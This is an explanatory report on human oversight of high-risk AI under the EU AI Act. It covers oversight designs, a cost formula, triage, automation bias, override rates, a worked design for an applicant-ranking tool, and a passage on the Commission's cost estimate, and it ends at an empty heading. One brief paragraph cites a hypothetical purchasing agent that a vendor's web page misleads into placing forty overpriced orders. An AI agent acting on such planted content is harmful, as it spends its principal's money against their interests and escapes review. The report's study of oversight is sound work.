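# Human-in-the-loop designs for high-risk AI: meeting the legal requirements and the cost over time

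## Human oversight, its forms and how its cost is counted

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people monitor, interpret, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. Banks, hospitals and welfare offices use AI systems to score applicants, read scans or match records. Some laws place strict duties on the uses that could do the most damage, and a system covered by those duties because of its use is called a high-risk AI system. The main such law in the European Union is the AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Many deployers comply by appointing a reviewer, who checks the system's outputs and can confirm or override them.

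Reviewers are paid every year, so it matters whether the cost of review falls as a system matures and, if it does, whether reviewers still catch errors. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so for now the evidence has to come from older systems and from systems under other rules.

Paying someone to oversee a system does not guarantee that the oversight will be effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that simply adding a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

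### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches to human oversight. In a human-in-the-loop design, an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, if a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, no letter goes out until a loan officer signs. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. An operator might watch a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and step in when something looks wrong. The third approach, human-in-command, is higher-level supervision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, describes it as including the power to decide when to use the system at all. A hospital committee exercises this kind of supervision when it restricts a scan-reading tool to certain groups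 of patients, as does a compliance officer who orders the tool's retraining after reading patients' reports.

In-the-loop and on-the-loop designs are easy to confuse because both can put the same employee in front of the same screen. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" in an in-the-loop design, where the process stops, and a "switch" in an on-the-loop design, where it continues. For example, an employee who must press a button to approve a payment is a gate, while one who has thirty seconds to veto it is a switch. One machine can use both designs. A car may wait for the driver to confirm each lane change but choose its own route unless the driver objects.

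Baum and Laux argue that "oversight" in the legal sense is properly an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Such a person need not take part in every decision. Someone whose approval the process requires is part of that process, and a clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux accept that in many workplaces the only plausible overseer is the person already doing the approving, but they treat this double role as a hazard that the design should mitigate, for instance by putting a second, independent supervisor above the first.

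Their proposal is scholarly, and they say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. It still matters a great deal for cost, because if they are right, a deployer could in principle satisfy a duty of oversight without paying someone to look at every output. That would fit what practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expect. Nearly all agreed that in-the-loop is the current default, and many anticipated a move to on-the-loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In a defence case from the same interviews, national law rules out the move because it requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. Even where the move is allowed, it may not make the remaining job easier. Baum and Laux point out that watching a process without taking part in it demands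 sustained vigilance from someone who has less and less practice.

### A formula for the yearly cost

A simple formula makes different designs comparable:

yearly cost = F + N × r × t × w

F is the fixed cost of training, software and audits. N is the number of outputs a year, and the review share, r, is the fraction of them that a person examines, so N × r is the number of reviews a year. Each review takes t hours, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs w. In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025), experts grading AI-made professional work took an average of 109 minutes per piece, at a cost of $86, so w was about $47. Checking whether two photographs show the same face takes far less time, and this difference in t accounts for much of the difference in cost between kinds of oversight.

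The review share is the term that deployers have most power to cut. They do it by triage, a rule that sends some outputs to a person and lets the rest pass, usually by risk or by the system's own confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for when a review is worth its price. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, e the chance that it is still wrong after review, L the loss from an error and c the cost of one review (t × w). Accepting the output unseen costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs c + e × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

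p − e > c / L

If a review costs €4, an error costs €200 and there is a 1% chance of an error remaining after review, only outputs with more than a 3% chance of being wrong are worth reviewing. If an error costs €2,000, that threshold falls to 1.2%, so using a single confidence threshold for every kind of output makes little sense. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of waiting, because when reviewers are scarce, time spent on a fairly safe draft delays everything behind it.

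How far r can fall depends on the system, and accuracy is a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error, where a caught error takes ten minutes to repair and a missed one takes ten hours to undo. In this model, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Before checking can stop, someone must check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the system has reached that level.

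Better interfaces lower t, for example by placing the source passage beside the figure the reviewer has to verify. Triage can raise t, because the cases it leaves for people tend to be the hard ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites research in which automation condensed and intensified people's work instead of lightening it as expected. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for more than one person to check high-stakes decisions independently, which roughly doubles the hours.

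Hiring cheaper labour lowers w. Large technology companies have done this in content moderation. The EDPS notes that they often outsource the work to subcontractors whose staff judge each item within seconds and in poor conditions.

F per output falls as volume grows, but F itself may rise. The EDPS checklist calls for onboarding with exercises built on known failures, periodic audits, and a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes. It also calls for deployers to test periodically how well staff decide without the system. These tests matter because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), supervising automation erodes the skills that supervision requires. A deployer that reviews less may therefore have to spend more on keeping its reviewers competent.

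The number of outputs, N, tends to grow with automation because organisations produce more when each output is cheaper. Suppose a deployer's outputs grow from 100,000 to 400,000 a year while triage cuts the share reviewed from 100% to 40%. The cost figures below assume six minutes per review, €40 an hour and a fixed cost of €200,000.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (N) | 100,000 | 400,000 | +300% |
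| Review share (r) | 100% | 40% | −60% |
| Reviews (N × r) | 100,000 | 160,000 | +60% |
| Reviews per output | 1.0 | 0.4 | −60% |
| Total yearly cost | €600,000 | €840,000 | +40% |
| Unit cost of oversight | €6.00 | €2.10 | −65% |

The total yearly cost of oversight has grown by €240,000, while the unit cost (yearly spending divided by outputs) has fallen by almost two thirds. A claim that oversight "gets cheaper" is therefore unclear unless its author specifies which figure is meant. To hold the total steady with four times the outputs, the deployer would have had to cut the review share to 25%. If the cases left for people took ten minutes each instead of six, the total would more than double, to about €1.27 million, though the unit cost would still fall to about €3.17.

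### Errors that get through

The cost of oversight includes salaries, overheads and the errors that still take effect, either because nobody checked the output or because the reviewer missed them. Each such error costs L on average. Often someone other than the deployer bears that cost, such as an applicant wrongly refused a loan, so it may never appear in the deployer's accounts.

Once these losses are counted, a cheaper review can cost more overall. In the example of 160,000 reviews, halving the time for each from six minutes to three saves the deployer €320,000. If hurried reviewers then leave errors in 2.5% of the outputs they check, up from 1%, there are 2,400 more errors a year, which cost €480,000 at €200 each. The faster review saves money overall only if an error costs less than about €133. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends reporting it so that readers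 can apply their own estimate of what an error costs.

Too much trust in the system produces the same trade-off. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the system to be ten times more reliable than it is spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. In a small experiment, Lijo also had an AI reviewer check briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may behave differently, but one would expect the effect to be in the same direction.

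Unreviewed errors can also multiply. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that is misled by a vendor's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. In their model of such spreading errors, the lowest-cost arrangement reviews about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is roughly 0.3 times the cost of a review, and more than nine in ten when it is 0.8 times. They acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment, so the model indicates only how the lowest-cost review rate might change with expected harm, not what the rate should be in practice.

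Review can even reduce accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated triage for an environmental AI system that was right 92.7% of the time without review. Accuracy rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time. With reviewers at 70%, it fell to 84.2%, even though the triage rule accounted for their weakness and sent them fewer cases. Review improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the system on the cases that triage selects, which is difficult when the system is good.

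People often fail to meet it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, distinguishes omission errors, in which the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload and time pressure among the conditions that make the bias more likely, and a deployer creates both by reducing t. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is ending.

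### Reading an override rate

The override rate is the fraction of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. It is easy to record, but a low rate alone does not show that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped thinking. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 outputs from each of two systems and override 100 from each. Both override rates are 1%, even if the reviewers caught all 100 of the first system's errors and missed 900 of the second system's 1,000.

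A high override rate is also hard to interpret. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings on average, and expert assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. Research on courts and child-protection services has produced opposite results. American judges often override a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that these overrides typically do harm, though *Man and machine* (2026) cites evidence that some judges outperform the algorithm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child-maltreatment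 hotline were less likely to follow their risk tool when it displayed a wrong score, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

To tell these situations apart, a deployer has to know how many errors there were to catch. The EDPS checklist suggests planting artificial errors among the real outputs and recording how reviewers respond, which gives a catch rate directly. It also suggests auditing a fixed sample of decision logs, with 10% as an example. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes also measuring the time reviewers spend and examining individual cases qualitatively. Most of the cost of these checks belongs in F, so a deployer that cuts its review share still pays it.

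## The EU AI Act: building oversight into a high-risk system

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what people must be able to do while a high-risk system is in use and leaves providers and deployers to work out how. It doesn't specify what share of outputs people must review, how long each review must take or what share of errors they must catch. This freedom greatly affects cost, because only one of the article's five paragraphs, on remote biometric identification, requires anyone to check an output before the deployer acts on it.

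### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text published online, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. This duty covers the interface as well as the model. A tool that gave staff a score but no way to examine or change it would be hard to defend under this paragraph, however accurate the score was.

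Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a busy manager treating a recommendation as a decision. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, and it cannot substitute for meeting them.

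Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a loan system might program it to hold back every refusal until someone signs off, or instruct banks to have a loan officer check refusals. The bank's staff do the same work in both cases, but the bank can't skip the check if it is built into the system.

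Paragraph 4 contains the best-known part of the article. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
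- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

They need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

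In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that someone be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. That reading fits Baum and Laux's view of oversight as an on-the-loop role, and it allows triage unless another law requires a person to decide.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the authority to do so have separately verified and confirmed it. Much of the protection comes from the checks being separate. If each checker misses one false match in five, two working independently will both miss about one in twenty-five. If the second simply endorses the first one's answer, the pair will still miss one in five and cost twice as much as a single check.

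The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rest of Article 14 still applies to these systems, including a police force's face-matching system.

### What makes oversight effective

The article does not define "effective", although the duty depends on that word. Sterz and colleagues propose a definition with four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet.

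*Causal power* means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. A reviewer lacks it if nobody reads their objections or if the stop button is broken. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not perfectly, to recognise a risk and see which action would reduce it. *Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it through. A person may lack it if they have barely slept or if their job is so dull that anyone's attention would drift. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risks. Someone who does not care about the job fails this condition, and a racist who uses an admissions tool's override to push down applicants of colour fails it much more seriously.

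On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. A reviewer who lacks one of them is therefore not morally responsible for the errors that get through, even if an employer has named them as the person in charge. Gaube and colleagues warn about this arrangement, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do so.

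The five abilities in Article 14(4) cover most of these conditions. Sterz and colleagues connect overriding and stopping the system with causal power and self-control, and understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias relates to both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law regulates conduct and rarely regulates motives. The comparison also shows some gaps in Article 14(4), which mentions interpreting the system's output but not its input, and automation bias but not exhaustion, low motivation or other biases.

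Sterz and colleagues concede that the definition is as general as the Act. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the setting, and they leave open how effective a person must be. Their conditions help a designer find out why a reviewer is failing, but don't set a minimum standard for a regulator to apply.

### What the deployer must add

Much of what a reviewer needs can come only from the employer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A junior clerk who needs a manager's permission to disagree with the system may not have the required authority.

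Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses makes or helps make decisions about them.

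Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider indicates. The provider's instructions can therefore determine much of the labour cost. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every rejected application, each customer takes on a large and permanent expense. An instruction to "remain attentive" adds almost no cost, so providers that compete on price have a reason to prefer it.

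### Designing a tool that ranks job applicants

The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and having a recruiter make the final decision does not by itself change that. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff, describes how such software typically operates. It extracts skills, education and past jobs from each CV and turns them into numerical vectors. It then measures how close each vector is to that of the job description, or asks a language model for a recommendation. It ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the decision.

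A hypothetical company receives 20,000 applications a year for 400 vacancies, or 50 for each. Its tool proposes eight of the 50 for interview. If recruiters read only those eight, they would never see a qualified applicant whom the tool had wrongly ranked thirtieth, and nobody would learn of the error. The company therefore has a recruiter read fifteen applications per vacancy: the eight proposed, the next five in the ranking and two drawn at random from the rest. The review share is 30%, or 6,000 applications a year. At six minutes each and €40 an hour, that costs €24,000, compared with €80,000 for reading all 20,000.

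The Act does not prescribe this arrangement. The arrangement's features support the abilities in Article 14(4) as follows, where t is again the time per review and F is the fixed cost.

| Feature | Ability it serves | Who supplies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CV beside the extracted data | Interpret the output | Provider | Software (F) |
| Recruiter's own judgement before the score | Remain aware of automation bias | Provider and deployer | Longer reviews (t) |
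| Confidence by type of job, with reasons | Understand the system; interpret the output | Provider | Testing (F) |
| Override without extra paperwork | Override | Provider and deployer | Very little |
| Stop function with manual fallback | Stop | Provider and deployer | Spare staff time (F) |
| Logs | Monitor | Provider and deployer | Storage and analysis (F) |
| Caseload limit | Monitor; remain aware of automation bias | Deployer | Longer reviews (t) |
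| Training on known errors | Understand the system | Provider and deployer | Staff time (F) |
| Planted errors | Remain aware of automation bias | Provider and deployer | Some extra reviews |

Seeing a score first can distort how a recruiter reads an application. Sterz and colleagues cite research on this effect, known as anchoring, in which people selectively notice information that agrees with a number they have just seen. One remedy is to withhold the system's output until the person has reached a judgement. The company's tool shows the fifteen applications in random order without scores. After the recruiter has marked each one "interview" or "reject", the tool reveals its ranking and highlights the disagreements. If this raises the time per application from six minutes to nine, the yearly cost rises to €36,000, still less than half the cost of reading everything.

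However, asking people to repeat a machine's work can be inefficient and unpleasant for them. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. All four groups concluded that this was inefficient, and some participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

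Participants found the work more pleasant when they looked for a particular kind of error. One searched for students the system might have wrongly failed, and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. Another focused on answers with full marks. This seemed efficient, but the participant felt bad about taking points away.

Faas and colleagues identified four needs from these sessions: a clear understanding of one's role, insight into how the AI system works, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. The workshops were small, the task was short, and the analysis covered how people approached and experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. Still, bored or resentful reviewers are unlikely to keep the self-control and fitting intentions that effective oversight needs. The company can respond by limiting the repeated work to fifteen applications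 per vacancy and telling recruiters to look specifically for qualified people whom the tool has ranked too low.

Two of the workshop groups also chose a single button to finish the whole task instead of an "accept" or "reject" decision for each answer. That discourages needless regrading, but it would suit recruitment badly. If taking no action counts as agreement, the log will not show whether the recruiter read and approved an application or never opened it.

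The workshop participants wanted to know where the system was weak. Faas and colleagues suggest that an average certainty for each type of exercise might convey this better than a score for every answer. The equivalent for the ranking tool is a statement that it performs well on accounting jobs and poorly on jobs where applicants have unusual careers. Recruiters can then spend more time on the second group. The tool explains each individual score by highlighting the CV passages that most affected it.

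It also shows the original CV beside the data it extracted. Punzi and colleagues note that extraction often goes wrong because CVs vary so much in layout and phrasing. A recruiter who sees only the extracted version cannot tell if the software has dropped, for example, five years of experience. Showing the original also fills a gap that Sterz and colleagues found in Article 14(4), which does not cover the system's input.

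A provider that builds its tool on another company's language model may struggle to supply accurate information about the tool's confidence. Punzi and colleagues describe how a provider that lacks technical information from the model's developer has more difficulty demonstrating compliance, and how the employer then has more difficulty overseeing the tool. The provider can still measure the whole tool's accuracy on its own test applications, but must repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

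**Overriding without penalty.** Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they doubt they can justify it well. The company therefore asks the recruiter for one line of explanation whether they agree or disagree with the tool, so both choices take the same effort. It also leaves agreement with the tool out of performance reviews.

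Conflicting duties, like paperwork, can discourage people from correcting a system. In another of Sterz and colleagues' examples, an HR manager has to invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the system. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager will be inclined to leave the unfairness alone. The company can reduce this conflict by having someone outside the hiring department handle suspected unfairness.

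**Stopping the tool.** A ranking tool's safe state is mostly administrative. When a recruiter presses stop, the tool stops ranking, holds back all rejection letters and sends new applications to a queue for people to read. The button is easy to program, but reading the queue requires staff. The company receives about 770 applications in two weeks, and reading them all without the tool would take 77 hours instead of the usual 35. A company that can't staff those 42 extra hours will be reluctant to stop the tool even when it should, and will then lack causal power in practice despite having the button.

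For each application, the log records the tool's version, the input, the score, the time the recruiter spent, both of the recruiter's decisions and the explanation. The company can use these records to calculate its review share, review time and override rate. It can also find errors that no single review could reveal. For example, if the tool shortlists 18% of men and 14% of women with similar qualifications, an analyst with a year of logs would notice the gap, but a recruiter reading fifteen applications at a time would not. Gaube and colleagues call this analysis of logs systemic oversight. They distinguish it from real-time oversight of individual outputs and add a third layer, compliance, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Recruiters' reviews provide only real-time oversight, so a deployer that pays for nothing else lacks the other two layers.

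**Caseload.** The Act does not limit how many outputs one person may review, but it would be hard to argue that someone with 15 seconds per CV has the "necessary support". The company limits each recruiter to 30 applications a day, which take four and a half hours to read at nine minutes each. At that rate, the year's 6,000 applications take one recruiter 200 working days. Some of the workshop groups included similar protections in their interface designs, such as reminders to take a break or to finish after a certain time.

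New recruiters train on past cases in which the tool was wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a system's errors during training can become better at spotting them later. Working through these cases teaches recruiters what this tool's mistakes look like, which a general warning about automation bias does not.

The company plants errors by inserting 200 fictional applications a year, one for every two vacancies. Each describes a well-qualified person, but the tool is set to rank it low. Recruiters know that some applications are fictional but not which ones, and the software removes them before anyone arranges an interview.

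Recruiters decide once before they see the ranking and once after, so the results separate the mistakes they make on their own from those they make because of the tool. Suppose they choose "interview" for 170 of the 200 good applicants at first but keep that decision for only 140 after seeing the low rank. They missed 30 on their own and rejected another 30 because the tool disagreed. The 30 they changed their minds about are a direct measure of automation bias, which a new interface might reduce. The 30 they missed at first call for better training or more time. Reading the fictional applications takes 30 hours a year and costs €1,200.

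### Checklists and experiments

The company now has to show that its oversight complies with the law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods. At one end, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the reviewer has had adequate training and been told about the tendency to trust the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. At the other end, researchers have reviewers work with the system for a set period and observe whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

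Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a deployer can satisfy every item while its reviewers miss most errors. A tick beside "staff know about automation bias" is weak evidence that they resist it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer argues that regulators can observe procedures, such as the appointment and training of a reviewer, but cannot readily observe the capability that the law requires. Some deployers lack even these procedures. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

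Experiments can measure directly whether reviewers catch errors, but they take a lot of reviewers' time and need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction to plan and run them and interpret the results. Suppose the company tests ten recruiters, each of whom reads 200 applications containing 20 planted errors. At nine minutes per application, the test takes 300 hours and costs €12,000 in recruiters' time alone. Comparing two interfaces with separate groups of this size would double the time and cost, and the company might have to test again after a major update or a change of staff. Results from one setting may not hold in another, so a small employer cannot simply rely on a study from a large bank.

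Smaller tests give less precise estimates. If one recruiter catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200 caught, the range narrows to 63% to 76%. These ranges are calculated as if each planted error were an independent trial, but the real uncertainty is somewhat greater because some recruiters are more careful than others.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. Planting errors in ordinary work is a cheaper compromise. The company already plants 200 a year for €1,200, a tenth of the price of the separate experiment, because its recruiters would be reading the surrounding applications anyway. But this method doesn't let the company compare designs under controlled conditions, and it shows how recruiters perform only on the kinds of error the company thought to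 plant.

A catch rate still needs a benchmark. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. The first is handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, in which people identify bad outputs while the system appears to be working. The third is synergy, in which people rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, and the two together may outperform either alone. The company could pass a test of handover but fail one of synergy.

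Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a deployer can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. The same uncertainty may deter small businesses without a compliance department from using AI at all.

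### Standards and dates

Technical standards are supposed to settle some of these questions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the European Commission then checks whether they reflect the law. If the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this "presumption of conformity". Courts can still examine whether the oversight was effective, as Sterz and colleagues point out.

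Only one such standard, EN 18286, is in place. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard to support the Act, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It is a standard for the provider's quality management system, the procedures by which a provider manages its own compliance, and not for human oversight.

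The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, opened it for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening in response to alerts and monitoring continuously, so the draft is evidently not limited to designs in which a person approves each output. Other clauses cover overloaded reviewers, testing for automation bias and the independence of people who check biometric matches. A firm requirement to test for automation bias would make compliance depend less on checklists and add to the fixed cost of oversight. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so much of that cost could fall first on these providers, who would presumably pass it on in their prices. A companion standard on logging went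 out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

ISO/IEC is also preparing international guidance for organisations of every type, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025). It reached the draft-for-comment stage in November 2025, and DIN lists no later version. Following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that presumption requires a reference in the Official Journal.

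These delays helped to change the law's timetable. The high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the *Official Journal of the European Union* and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. One of its recitals states that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* confirms that Article 26 follows the same two dates. The Omnibus also requires the Commission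 to issue guidelines on Article 26, so deployers should eventually get official advice on what competence, authority and support mean in practice.

A related duty has applied since February 2025. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures on their staff's AI literacy, so some already pay for training. The Omnibus softened this duty in July 2026, and the new wording does not require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

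Nobody can yet observe the cost of operating a system under Articles 14 and 26, and the EU's official figures are forecasts. Evidence may also arrive later than the dates suggest, because a system already on the market when the duties start to apply falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private employer that buys a ranking tool in 2027 and never substantially alters it could use it for years without these costs.

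## The EU's official estimate of what oversight costs

Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it paid for a study of what the Act's planned requirements would cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, put human oversight at €7,764 a year per AI system. The authors worked at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Their figure has three parts:

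- €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time;
- €500 for software, such as a tool that detects anomalies;
- €864 for 27 hours of staff time, spent on hiring, software upgrades and training.

Oversight was the second most expensive of five requirements, after robustness and accuracy, which was put at €10,733. The other three covered training data, record-keeping and information for users. The five together came to €29,277 a year, about 17% of the €170,000 assumed cost of a typical system. The estimate presents the whole sum as a yearly cost, though a company would presumably not repeat all 27 hours of hiring, upgrades and training every year.

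For most requirements, Renda and colleagues listed the tasks involved, took the minutes for each from a table that the German government uses, and multiplied by an average wage of €32 an hour. They warned that this method did not suit oversight well. Their only source was a 2020 policy paper, which described arrangements ranging from a person who approves every output to a car that stops by itself in poor visibility. They did not know which kind of oversight the law would count as meaningful, how many existing systems fell short, or whether companies would have to redesign those systems. To give a figure anyway, they assumed that oversight would take a tenth of a data scientist's time.

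Companies consulted for the study said €32 was too low. The study's response was that these companies operated in richer countries and that an EU average was reasonable. The study also left out legal advice, for which it reported fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour.

### Two hundred hours a year

To estimate costs for the whole market, Renda and colleagues defined an "AI unit" as €170,000 worth of AI. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units and is assigned two tenths of a data scientist. The estimate therefore rises with the system's price, regardless of how many decisions the system makes.

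This produces odd results when several companies buy the same product. In one of the study's examples, a developer sells a system to three companies for €50,000 each. The sales total a little less than one unit, so the estimate allows about €6,850 for overseeing all three systems, or less than €2,300 per company. In practice, each company would need its own overseer, because an employee of one bank, for example, cannot override another bank's decisions. The study deliberately treated developers and users of AI as one group, on the reasoning that costs pass down the supply chain. This is convenient for calculating a market total but is little help in predicting what any one deployer will spend.

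At €32 an hour, €6,400 a year pays for 200 hours of oversight, or about four hours a week. If each review takes five minutes, that is enough for 2,400 reviews a year.

| Decisions a year | Hours to review them all | Cost at €32 an hour | Share that 200 hours covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 | €2,667 | 100% |
| 2,400 | 200 | €6,400 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 1,667 | €53,333 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 8,333 | €266,667 | 2.4% |
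| 1,000,000 | 83,333 | €2.67 million | 0.24% |

Reviewing 100,000 decisions costs about €267,000, almost 42 times the €6,400 in the estimate. If the data scientist reviewed them all in 200 hours, each would get about seven seconds. Triage reduces the review time but may not bring it down to 200 hours. The hypothetical recruiting company described earlier reviews only 30% of its applications and still needs 900 hours a year.

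The official estimate includes only F, the fixed cost in the formula introduced at the start. It has no term for extra reviews, so if a system's decisions grow from 100,000 to a million a year, the estimated cost per decision falls from about 8 cents to less than 1 cent.

In the study's defence, an estimate of a law's cost should include only what the law adds. If a bank's loan officers already read all 100,000 applications and would keep doing so without the AI Act, the bank still has to pay the €267,000 for oversight, but it is not a cost of the Act.

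### When the low figure is right

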